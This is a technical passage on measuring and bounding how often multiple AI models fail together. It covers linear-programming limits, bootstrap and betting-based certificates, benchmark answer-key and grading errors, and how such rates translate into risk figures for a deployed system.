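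*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses a weaker formula for language models, Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the rate of wrong majorities using only the mean and variance of the number of correct answers. For the models with φ = 0.3, it gives an upper bound of 19.8%, which is worse than the 16.7% that follows from the error rates alone. The bound falls as φ falls, but this doesn't show that the vote becomes more accurate, because the actual error rate need not equal the bound.

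### Linear programming over failure patterns

One method covers all these cases, including unequal error rates and incomplete sets of measurements. *On the probability of Boolean functions of events* (2020) traces it back to George Boole in the nineteenth century, and Theodore Hailperin gave it its modern form in 1965:

1. List all 2^m failure patterns and treat the probability of each as an unknown. The unknowns can't be negative and must add up to 1.
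2. Write one equation for each measured rate. The probabilities of all patterns in which models i and j both fail, for example, must add up to p_ij.
3. Add up the probabilities of the patterns with at least k failures.
4. Find the largest and smallest values that this sum can take.

The equations and the sum involve no products of unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. No tighter limits can be derived from the measurements, because each limit is the true value under some joint distribution with the measured rates.

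With three models, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take models A, B and C with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Suppose that A and B fail together on 2% of inputs, A and C on 3%, and B and C on 5%. Let t be the unknown probability that all three fail. Every other pattern then follows by subtraction:

| Models that fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | t |
| Only A and B | 2% − t |
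| Only A and C | 3% − t |
| Only B and C | 5% − t |
| Only A | t |
| Only B | 3% + t |
| Only C | 12% + t |
| None | 75% − t |

No probability can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 2%. The first four rows add up to 10% − 2t, so a majority is wrong on between 6% and 10% of inputs. Model A alone is wrong on only 5%, so the vote is worse than its best member, and this conclusion requires no assumption about dependence.

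If three models each have an error rate of 10% and each pair errs together 4% of the time, the same calculation puts the majority's error rate between 4% and 12%. The imaginary pools X and Y, used earlier to show that the effective number can mislead, have majority error rates at the two ends of that range.

### How the problem grows

Each additional model doubles the number of unknowns. Twenty models have about a million possible failure patterns, and the 67 models that Chen tested have more than 10^20. Ramachandra and Natarajan point out that even deciding whether any joint distribution has a given list of pair rates is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method.

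Exchangeable models make the problem much smaller. If all the models have the same error rate p and all the pairs the same joint error rate q, the analyst needs only the probabilities v_0, …, v_m of each failure count. These satisfy three equations:

Σ v_s = 1

Σ s v_s = mp

Σ [s(s − 1)/2] v_s = [m(m − 1)/2] q

For 67 models, this leaves 68 unknowns. The simplification loses nothing, because the analyst can turn any solution into a full joint distribution with the required rates by dividing v_s equally among all the patterns with s failures. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove this for independent pairs, and the same argument works for any common value of q. It also works within groups, so ten models of one kind and ten of another need 11 × 11 = 121 unknowns instead of about a million.

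The short version also works for models with different failure rates, with sums of their actual rates on the right-hand side. The limits remain valid but may be loose. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example of 12 events with probabilities from 6.5% to 97%, in which every pair is independent. The sums alone give an upper limit of 3.8% on the probability that all 12 occur together. The full program lowers this to 0.64%, which is the probability that the two least likely events both occur.

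For large pools, measuring the correlation often still leaves a wide range of possible values for the risk of joint failure. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, studied portfolios of 100 exchangeable loans. They proved that the extreme distributions for a given default rate and correlation give positive probability to at most three different numbers of defaults, which makes the limits easy to find. With a default rate of 1.7% and a correlation of 1/6, the number of defaults that a bank has a 99% chance of not exceeding could be anywhere from 2 to 55. A beta-binomial model fitted to the same two figures gives only a single value, 29.

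### Allowing for sampling error

The rates in these calculations come from finite tests, so they are uncertain too. An analyst can replace each rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true rate with at least the stated probability for any test size. The chance that at least one interval misses its true rate grows with the number of intervals. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among them, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each of J intervals may miss with probability at most 5%/J.

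The linear program then requires each rate to lie in its interval instead of equalling a single value. If all the intervals contain the true rates, the true joint distribution satisfies these constraints, so its threshold-failure rate must lie within the limits. Suppose the rates in the example with models A, B and C came from 1,000 test inputs. Using six intervals, each at 99.2% confidence, widens the range for the rate of wrong majorities from 6–10% to about 3–14%.

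Bhardwaj and colleagues use this method to certify systems of AI agents. Their certificate is a lower limit on the probability that every agent succeeds, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper limit on P(S ≥ 1). Error rates alone would often not be enough to certify anything. If four agents each fail 25% of the time, the lower limit is zero, because their failures might never overlap and so together cover every input.

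In a test of the method, four copies of one model each worked on the same 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

| Measured success rates | Possible range, ignoring sampling error | Certified lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single agents and 6 pairs | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| Also 4 groups of three | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

Adding the groups of three raised the certified reliability by more than 16 percentage points without any new missions. The middle column shows that most of the remaining shortfall came from sampling error, not from uncertainty about the form of dependence. Sampling error accumulates because the program can use the least favourable value in every interval at once.

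Measuring more groups can also make the certificate worse, since each new interval takes a share of the permitted error and widens the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by dividing the error among all 14 rates from the start. This lowers the limit from 0.2455 to 0.2357 when only ten rates are in use, but an extra measurement then never makes the certificate worse.

The certificate makes no assumption about how the agents' failures depend on one another, but it assumes that the missions are independent draws from the usage distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked how much this independence assumption matters by treating the test as if it had a third fewer missions, a larger correction than their data suggested. The certified limits fell by at most 2.7 points.

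### When more data make a bound worse

A fitted copula would give a tighter limit than the linear program. An analyst can put a confidence bound on that limit with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data, refits the copula and measures how much the results vary. But Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a bound can become almost certain to be wrong as the amount of test data grows.

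The theorem assumes that the fitted model overstates the system's reliability by some fixed amount Δ, even when it matches the measured rates perfectly. It also assumes that the safety margin the bootstrap subtracts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test inputs, as such margins normally do. Under these conditions, the probability that the bound lies below the true reliability tends to zero as n grows.

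With little data, the margin may happen to be wide enough to cover the error Δ. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks but Δ does not, so the bound eventually stays above the true value. The bootstrap correctly measures how uncertain the fitted value is, but not whether it is the right value to estimate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed an example with three components. Each succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Under a Gaussian copula fitted to these rates, all three succeed 39.2% of the time, but under a different distribution with the same rates, they do so only 33.0% of the time. The next table shows how often a nominal 95% bound was correct in 200 simulated tests of each size.

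| Test inputs | Copula is wrong | Copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The limit from the linear program was correct in all of these simulations. The problem also affects estimates of joint failure. In the example, all three components fail 26.5% of the time, while the copula implies 20.4%.

The theorem shows that a narrow bootstrap interval is not evidence that the model behind it is correct. It does not show that copulas usually fit AI models badly. The example is the most unfavourable distribution with those pair rates, and a Gaussian copula predicted the failures of Kohli's nine judges well. A model that errs on the side of caution would also keep its coverage. In this example, testing the three components together and counting how often all three succeeded could have revealed the mistake.

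### A bound for continuous monitoring

The guarantees so far assume that the analyst fixes the size of the test in advance. A team that checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look good has many chances to stop on a lucky result, so an ordinary 95% bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with an imaginary bet against the claim that a system is too unreliable. Let p_0 be the success rate that the team wants to exceed, and let y be 1 if the whole system succeeds on a mission and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each mission multiplies it by

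1 + λ(y − p_0)

where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/p_0, chosen before the mission. With p_0 = 80% and λ = 0.625, a success multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. If the system really succeeds 80% of the time, the bettor gains nothing on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore look after every mission and certify the system as soon as wealth reaches 20, which would take 26 successes in a row at this bet size. In 8,000 simulated runs with a true success rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.7% led to a false certificate for any of the six bet sizes tried.

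When models vote, y can indicate whether fewer than k of them failed, so the method applies directly to threshold failures. It assumes nothing about how the models' failures are related, and it does not even require missions to be independent.

The betting test needs a stricter definition of "too unreliable": the probability of success on the next mission never exceeds p_0, given everything that has happened so far. An average success probability of p_0 is not enough. For example, if a single coin toss decides whether a system succeeds on every mission or fails on every mission, each mission has a 50% chance of success, but a bet against p_0 = 50% would produce a false certificate half the time. A long run of easy inputs could mislead a team in a similar way.

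The certificate also never expires. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed a certified system 340 failures in a row, and it stayed certified. This is correct because the guarantee concerns whether wealth ever reaches 20. Detecting that a system has deteriorated requires a separate bet in the opposite direction.

### Counting threshold failures directly

If all the models have answered the same test questions, the simplest guarantee is a Clopper-Pearson interval based on the number of questions that at least k models failed. Computing it requires no assumption about how the models' failures depend on each other and no linear program.

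When the event never occurs in n independent inputs, the upper limit has a simple form. If its true probability is P, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − P)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for P gives approximately

P = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test of 1,000 inputs with no threshold failures thus shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million inputs. (The two-sided interval used for Chen's corrected test allows only 2.5% error at the upper end, which gives 3.7/n.) Continuous monitoring need not cost more: with the largest possible bet, certifying a failure rate below 0.1% also takes about 3,000 successes in a row, though a single failure would then wipe out almost all the wealth.

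Direct counting usually beats the linear program when both are possible. For the four agents that succeeded together on 53.3% of missions, it certifies a reliability of about 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the best of the linear programs. The difference is larger still for Kohli's judges:

| | At least five judges wrong | All nine judges wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by error rates and pair rates, ignoring sampling error | 11% to 54% | 0% to 18% |
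| 95% interval from direct counting | 26% to 32% | 4% to 7% |

The linear program is more useful when the full group has never been tested on the same inputs. For example, one team may have tested models A and B together while another tested B and C. If both tests represent the same usage distribution, the program can combine their results and leave out the equation for A and C. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use direct counts only when someone has confirmed that the whole system ran on each mission, and the linear program otherwise.

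### Where a fitted model is still useful

Neither kind of guarantee gives a tight limit for very rare events. In the experiment with 27 programs, five randomly chosen programs all failed on an average of 7.8 inputs per billion. The pair rates guarantee only a rate of at most 13,000 per billion, and adding the rates for groups of three lowers the limit to 1,100. If a particular group of five had never failed together on the million test inputs, direct counting would give a limit of 3,000 per billion. The beta-binomial model and the two copulas predicted between 1.7 and 30 per billion. None of these predictions is guaranteed, but all were within a factor of five of the observed rate.

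A guaranteed limit is still useful alongside such a prediction. An analyst who sees a prediction of 30 next to a limit of 13,000 can tell how much of the apparent safety depends on the assumed shape of the difficulty distribution. For the same programs, the all-or-nothing shock model predicted almost the highest value consistent with the pair rates.

Fitted dependence models can also give estimates for combinations of AI models that nobody has tested. A company considering a new model may know its error rate but not how often it fails together with the models already in use. The guaranteed range would then be too wide to be useful, but a copula with a typical latent correlation gives a provisional estimate that the company can correct after a joint test.

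In planning, a wrong estimate often does little harm. The beta-binomial curve fitted to Kohli's nine judges predicts that adding similar judges would barely improve the vote. Although this prediction isn't guaranteed, it is reason enough to spend the money on better judges instead.

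## What data does an estimate need, and what distorts it?

Fitted models, guaranteed limits and direct counts all start from the same kind of table, with a row for each AI model, a column for each question, and a mark for right or wrong in each cell. The number of errors in a column is the failure count S for that question. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of this kind with no empty cells, covering 71 models and 13,868 exam questions.

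None of the 71 models matched the answer key on one question about an election law. The key gives D, but of the six models whose answers are shown, five chose B and one chose A. The models may share a misunderstanding of constitutional law, or the key may be wrong. Either way, the question adds to the measured all-fail rate.

### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a group of models fails together on one input in 1,000. The table below shows what we could learn from tests of different sizes. Each interval is the Clopper-Pearson interval for a test in which the number of joint failures equals its average.

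| Test inputs | Joint failures on average | Chance of seeing none | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically 0% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Precision depends on the number of joint failures observed, not directly on the number of inputs. With K failures, the margin of error is about 2/√K of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within a fifth takes about 100 failures. If the true rate is one in 1,000, that means about 100,000 inputs. Showing only that the rate is below one in 500 takes fewer inputs. At the same true rate, a test of 10,000 inputs would show this with 95% confidence about 79% of the time.

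Many popular tests are far too small for either purpose. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, would show no joint failures 82% of the time.

### Questions that share a source

These calculations assume that the questions are drawn independently from the usage distribution. A model's answers to questions about the same document, or to questions produced by the same program, are often right or wrong together. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, some of them linked. One agent, based on the model GLM 5.3, made a sign error early in a linked set, and the error spread through the other problems in that set.

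Errors in answer keys can spread in the same way. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of tax problems whose reference answers came from a program that left out one rule. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

If each source supplies g questions, and c is the correlation between joint failures on two questions from the same source, then n questions carry as much information as

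n / (1 + (g − 1)c)

independent ones. This is the formula for the effective number of models, with questions in place of models. With ten questions per source and c = 0.2, a test of 10,000 questions is worth about 3,600.

An analyst who doesn't know c can resample whole sources:

1. Draw sources at random with replacement, as many as the test contains.
2. Keep all the questions from each source drawn, together with every model's answers to them.
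3. Calculate the joint failure rate in this new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The second step matters because drawing each model's answers separately would destroy the dependence the analyst wants to measure. If every question has its own source, the procedure is the same as resampling individual questions.

Resampling does not work when the test contains no joint failures, because every new sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The analyst can count sources instead. If none of 1,000 independent sources produced a joint failure, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of sources that would produce one. If all sources supply the same number of questions, the rate per question cannot be higher than that share.

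The same model can also appear in many data points. The 38 models that Tieman and Markou compared form 703 pairs, and each model belongs to 37 of them, so they resampled models instead of pairs. Chen fitted a regression to 455 groups of three models, and the ordinary bootstrap interval was about a third as wide as one that allowed for models shared between groups. Conclusions about models in general need this correction, but a company that wants the joint failure rate of five models it has already chosen only needs to resample the questions.

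### Random errors and stable errors

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let f_i(x) be the probability that model i fails on input x in a single run. If two models each answer once, with their randomness drawn independently, the probability that both fail is E[f_1 f_2], where the expectation is over inputs.

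Tieman and Markou ran every model five times on each question. For each pair of models, they compared every run of one with every run of the other, which gives 25 comparisons per question. If one model fails in three runs and the other in two, both fail in 6 of the 25 comparisons, or 24%. If they had used only each model's most common result, they would have counted no joint failure on this question.

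Repeated runs also show how much of a model's error is stable. The variance of its error indicator splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(f) + E[f(1 − f)]

Var(f) comes from questions that the model reliably gets right or wrong, and the rest of the variance in outcomes is run-to-run randomness. Among all pairs of runs of the same model on the same question, the share in which both fail, minus p², is an estimate of Var(f). Dividing Var(f) by p(1 − p) gives the correlation between two runs.

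In Chen's June analysis, this correlation was 0.80 for the best model in one group, so about four-fifths of its error variance was stable. Five runs of one question therefore carry as much information about the model's error rate as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.2, separate questions. A test with 200 questions and five runs of each produces 1,000 marks per model, but only as much information as about 240 independent questions.

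Different models of similar accuracy had an error correlation of 0.42. Run-to-run randomness lowers this figure. If all the models were as consistent as the best one, their underlying failure probabilities f_i would have a correlation of 0.42/0.80, or about 0.53. Rerunning a model can correct only its random errors, but a different model may also correct some of its stable ones.

The distinction also matters for very capable models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports results on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam that remained after experts removed faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 21.3% of attempts but failed all four attempts on only 8.6% of questions, so about 60% of its wrong attempts were on questions that it also solved at least once. An estimate of joint failure should therefore use as many runs per model as the deployed system will make.

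### Wrong answer keys

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one example, Jake brings six balloons to a park and then buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, but the answer key has 9 instead of 6.

Every model that understands this question gets it "wrong", so wrong keys are the main threat to the all-fail rate. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key and a the probability that every model misses such a key. Then

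measured all-fail rate = (1 − w)A + wa

If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, they can raise the measured rate of simultaneous failure by up to one percentage point. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and all the models correctly answer 90% of the questions with wrong keys. The measured rate would be about 1.0%, ten times the true rate, and a larger test would only make the wrong figure more precise. Better models make the problem worse because they agree on the right answer more often, so they are marked wrong together when the key is wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a weak model sometimes picks the same wrong answer as the key, which hides the error in the key.

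Error rates in real benchmarks are far too high to support an estimate of one in 1,000. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts marked 7 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions as unreliable. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that experts labeled 9 of 373 MMLU questions as flawed.

Faults are much more common among the questions that models seem to fail. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* had physicists examine the questions on which a grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol:

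| Benchmark | Questions examined | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The audit selected questions that one model had failed repeatedly, and only 12 of the 250 apparent failures were errors by the model. Questions that several strong models all fail are probably at least as suspect.

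Reference solutions can contain errors even when experts write them. Physicists who work in the relevant specialties wrote the problems for *TheoPhysEval*, yet several of their solutions contained subtle errors. GPT-6 Astra's answers to those problems looked wrong at first, but all proved right once the physicists corrected their solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

No agent solved the remaining problem, so the all-fail rate among the five agents was 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 11%. That one case is doubtful because Chandra and colleagues describe its prompt as slightly imprecise. The other four agents solved only problems that Astra also solved, so the all-fail rate equaled Astra's own failure rate, the highest value possible with these scores.

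### Finding the faulty questions

When most models disagree with the answer key, the key may be wrong. *FormInv* (2026) planted wrong labels in a small set of mathematical statements, and at least six of eight models disagreed with the label in each of the eight cases where the error changed the right answer. But agreement among models doesn't prove the key wrong, because they may share a gap in knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports that three suspicious GPQA-Diamond questions were checked by hand, and only one had independent support for a wrong key.

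*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to find faulty questions. Models with high total scores should do better on a sound question than models with low ones, so a negative correlation between success on a question and total score is a reason to check the question. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged by the paper's method had evident flaws.

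This method cannot work on the questions that matter most for the all-fail rate. When every model fails a question, its marks do not vary and the correlation is undefined, so somebody has to read the question. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions contributed at a workshop, sent every question that no model had solved back to its authors for another review.

Checking only the apparent failures would bias the estimate downwards, because when all the models give the same wrong answer as the key, their shared failure counts as a success. An analyst should therefore also check a random sample of the other questions. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) reviewed 800 randomly chosen questions about British public health guidance and estimated that 5.5% were invalid or ambiguous, with an interval from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of these had a second option as good as the official answer.

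### Graders and empty cells

Grading errors can be specific to a model or to a question. An early version of Chen's grader looked for the first letter in a response and misjudged models that wrote at length. Its accuracy figure for Llama 4 Maverick was off by 26 percentage points. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), counting only explicit final statements as answers lowered the GPQA-Diamond scores of three of twelve models by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Errors like these distort error rates and correlations, but they rarely make every model appear to fail on the same question.

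A grader that rejects the correct answer to a question has the same effect as a wrong answer key. For one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol gave P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit. A language model used as a grader can also accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake.

Cells can also be empty because a model refused, ran out of time or reached its output limit. On one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly reached its output limit and produced no valid answer, although it solved the same problem in a run without web access. An empty cell like this is a real failure if the deployed system will have the same limit. Otherwise, it is a fault of the test.

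If f models failed on a question and u cells are empty, S is between f and f + u. Counting the empty cells first as successes and then as failures gives a range for the rate of threshold failures. For the all-fail rate, one correct answer is enough to show that the models did not all fail on that question, however many other cells are empty. Dropping every incomplete question discards this information.

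### What multiple choice hides

All these problems affected an experiment in which Chen gave 18 models science questions from GPQA-Diamond without the answer options. Five AI judges decided by majority whether each response matched the reference answer. In the June results, all 18 models failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. There had been almost no such cases when the same questions included the options.

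Chen's September audit removed this result along with the others, so it is not evidence that free response causes joint failure. The original figures also depended heavily on the grading rule. The count fell from 10 to 3 if one judge's approval was enough, and rose to 19 if all the judges had to approve.

The 79 questions were also only those, out of 130, that every model answered. Chen expected including the other 51 to raise the rate, because the models that did answer them were less accurate. But a question doesn't count as an all-model failure if even one model got it right, so 10 failures among 79 questions could become anything from 10 to 61 among 130.

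Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures because models sometimes guess correctly. If no model knows the answer to a four-option question and each guesses independently, the probability that all m models miss it is (3/4)^m, which is 24% for five models and 0.6% for 18. Ten questions that none of 18 models could answer would thus produce an average of only 0.06 all-fail cases. Real models tend to choose the same attractive wrong option, so guessing hides fewer shared failures than this calculation suggests. Still, an all-fail rate near zero on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that the models will rarely all fail when they must write their own answers.

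Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured how much answer options help models on medical questions. The average accuracy of fourteen models fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Part of that drop may have come from questions that have several reasonable answers unless the options narrow them down. The strongest models could also reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, which suggests that they had seen those questions in training. Models may fail together less often on familiar questions than on new ones, though in this study accuracy stayed high on the questions that the models could not reconstruct.

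### Estimating joint failure without an answer key

Labels are expensive, and a deployed system receives new inputs that nobody has labeled. Gorbett and colleagues derive a lower bound, the consistency floor, that needs no labels. It uses pairs of contradictory claims and counts the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

In the earlier example, the floor caught six of the 10 shared errors. Here is one way in which all 100 pairs could divide:

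| What the two models accept | Pairs | Shared error? |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept both claims | 6 | Yes |
| One accepts both, the other only the false claim | 2 | Yes |
| Both accept only the false claim | 2 | Yes |
| Both accept the true claim, and at least one rejects the false claim | 80 | No |
| They accept no claim in common | 10 | No |

Without labels, the second, third and fourth rows look alike, because in each the models have exactly one accepted claim in common. An analyst can tell only that the shared error rate is between 6% and 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair would turn a correct agreement into a shared error without changing which claims the models accepted.

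The floor works best for models that contradict themselves. On RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another, the median floor over pairs of models was 20.6% when the models answered in words, and the actual shared error rate was 32.9%. The floor was this high partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. With one kind of probe, which reads the models' internal activity, the floor was 1.4% and the actual rate was 12.3%. These probes had learned from both sides of each pair of claims, so they gave consistent answers even when they were wrong.

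The guarantee also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims are true, accepting both is no error at all.

A more ambitious approach, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, infers error rates from how often models agree. It assumes that once the true answer is fixed, the models err independently. Take three models that answer yes-or-no questions and have the same error rate p, whichever answer is right. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

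agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

If each pair of models agrees on 82% of questions, their shared error rate p is 10%. The equation also has the solution 90%, so the method must also assume that the models beat chance. With three models, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out a separate error rate for each model.

If the errors have a φ of 0.5 and p is still 10%, each pair agrees on 91% of questions, and the same equation gives an error rate of 4.7%. The estimate of joint failure is much further off, because independent errors at 4.7% would make all three models fail on 0.01% of questions, while a beta-binomial model with the true error rate and φ gives 3.9%. Identical models would always agree, so the method would estimate their error rate as zero. Gorbett and colleagues found that, on film reviews, the Dawid-Skene estimate was below the measured shared error rate for most pairs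 of models.

Extensions for dependent classifiers assume something weaker than independence. In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell suggested choosing the error rates that explain the observed agreement with as little dependence as possible. In 2016, Jaffe and colleagues proposed that classifiers fall into groups. Members of a group may share errors through a hidden variable, but different groups err independently given the true answer. Grouping could account for errors shared by models from one company. Neither method can reveal a mistake that all the models make, because their answers would look the same if they were right.

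An analyst can avoid these assumptions by labelling a modest number of answers. When a question has only two possible answers, the models can all fail only if they all agree, so only the unanimous answers need labels. If the models are unanimous on 80% of inputs, and 25 of 1,000 randomly chosen unanimous answers are wrong, the all-fail rate is about 0.8 × 2.5%, or 2%.

Labelling the least certain claims first can find errors faster. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes both accepted by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. Among the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. Labelling only that tenth would therefore more than double the estimated error rate. To find errors quickly and still estimate their rate, an analyst can label many claims from that tenth and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two error rates by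 10% and 90%.

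## How does the estimate become a risk figure for a deployed system?

A test gives the probability P that at least k models fail on a single input. An operator usually needs to know what this means for a month or a year of use. If the system handles N independent inputs, the probability of at least one threshold failure is

1 − (1 − P)^N

With P = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 inputs a month, the probability of at least one threshold failure in a month is 63%. The system has one threshold failure a month on average, but 37% of months have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more.

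### When failures cluster

The formula assumes that P stays the same all month. A faulty model update, or a sudden change in what users ask, can raise P for weeks at a time. Suppose that the system averages 0.5 threshold failures in 99 months out of 100, and 50.5 in the remaining month, after a bad update. The long-run average is still one a month, but the distribution is very different:

| Threshold failures in a month | Constant P | Occasional bad update |
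|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 40% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| At least 30 | practically 0% | 1.0% |

Clustering makes months without failures more likely and disastrous months far more likely. A short record can easily miss this, because about 89% of years contain no bad month. In those years the operator would see around six failures, compared with the long-run average of 12 a year. Rerunning the joint test before each new version goes live would catch some bad updates, but not a change in the inputs.

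### Weighting by type of input

Test sets rarely contain each type of task in the same proportion as real use. HIP-LLM, a method for assessing single models, therefore estimates a failure rate for each type of task and weights it by how often that type occurs in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. Their method lets results on one type of task, such as programming in Python, inform the estimate for a related type, such as programming in C++. It also uses a set of priors (assumptions about failure rates before any data) instead of the usual single prior, and reports the range of resulting estimates. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so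 it does not suit agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

With several models, an analyst has to weight the joint failure rates, not the error rates of the individual models. Take two models that each fail on 1% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones, independently within each type. If 10% of inputs are hard, both models fail on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.41%

of inputs. Averaging the error rates first gives 2.9% for each model, and squaring that gives only 0.08%. If the share of hard inputs doubles to 20%, the joint failure rate nearly doubles too, to 0.81%.

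The weights are also uncertain. Suppose that 10 of 100 logged inputs were hard. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, which puts the joint failure rate between 0.21% and 0.71%. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, which extends HIP-LLM to systems of several models, proposes a different interval, in which a type that accounts for m of M logged inputs has an expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the strength of the prior. With s = 2, this gives a joint failure rate of 0.40% to 0.48%. This range is much narrower because it reflects only the choice of prior and leaves out sampling error.

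No reweighting can help with a type of input that the test didn't contain.

### When the combining rule fails

The software that combines the answers can also fail. If it does so with probability v, and the models cause a wrong result with probability F when it works, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)F

Adding models can lower F but not v. *More Agents, More Reliable?* applies this formula to a system that reads web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models read each page, and the system keeps every statement that a majority of them report. The researchers ran nine substances ten times each and lost three calls to server errors. They then weighted the results on the assumption that 80% of substances in use have two or more hazard statements:

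| | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate | Chance of ten tasks without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 69% to 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 26% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 0.9% to 1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% | 53% to 70% |
| Vote, fitted to its observed results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 60% to 89% |

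The vote was much better than the two weaker models, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. Anyone considering a vote should compare it with the best available model, since that is what they would otherwise use.

These ranges are too narrow because they show only how the estimate varies with the prior and treat ten runs on one substance as ten independent tests. All seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen's 30 were on three. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%. Nine substances are too few to tell whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

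Seven substances are also too few to measure dependence between the models' failures. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, although we would expect about three such runs if their failures were independent. But if one model fails on one of the seven substances and the other fails on three, there is a 4/7 chance that they have no failed substance in common by chance alone.

The researchers tried to allow for dependence with a beta factor, the share of failures by the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, that hit all three models. Raising it from 0 to 1 barely changed the result, from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%, because GPT-5-mini almost never fails and a shock that hits all three models must therefore be rare. The beta factor doesn't cover causes that only Gemini and Qwen share, even though the vote's main weakness is that these two can outvote GPT-5-mini. On substances with several hazard statements,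 Gemini and Qwen would fail together about 4% of the time if their failures were independent, but about 10% of the time if Qwen failed whenever Gemini did.

The vote's only failure came from the combining rule. When a Gemini call was lost, the rule required the other two models to agree, but Qwen had left out a statement. The calculation had assumed a 0.1% chance that the rule itself would fail. If that chance were 5%, the vote's estimated failure rate would rise to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone.

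### Choosing the threshold

Many systems use several models to raise an alarm, for example when a program contains a fault. The operator decides how many models must flag an item before the alarm sounds. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

Suppose that each of five models misses 10% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Both kinds of error follow a beta-binomial distribution with φ = 0.3:

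| Flags needed for an alarm | Faults missed | False alarms on sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9% |
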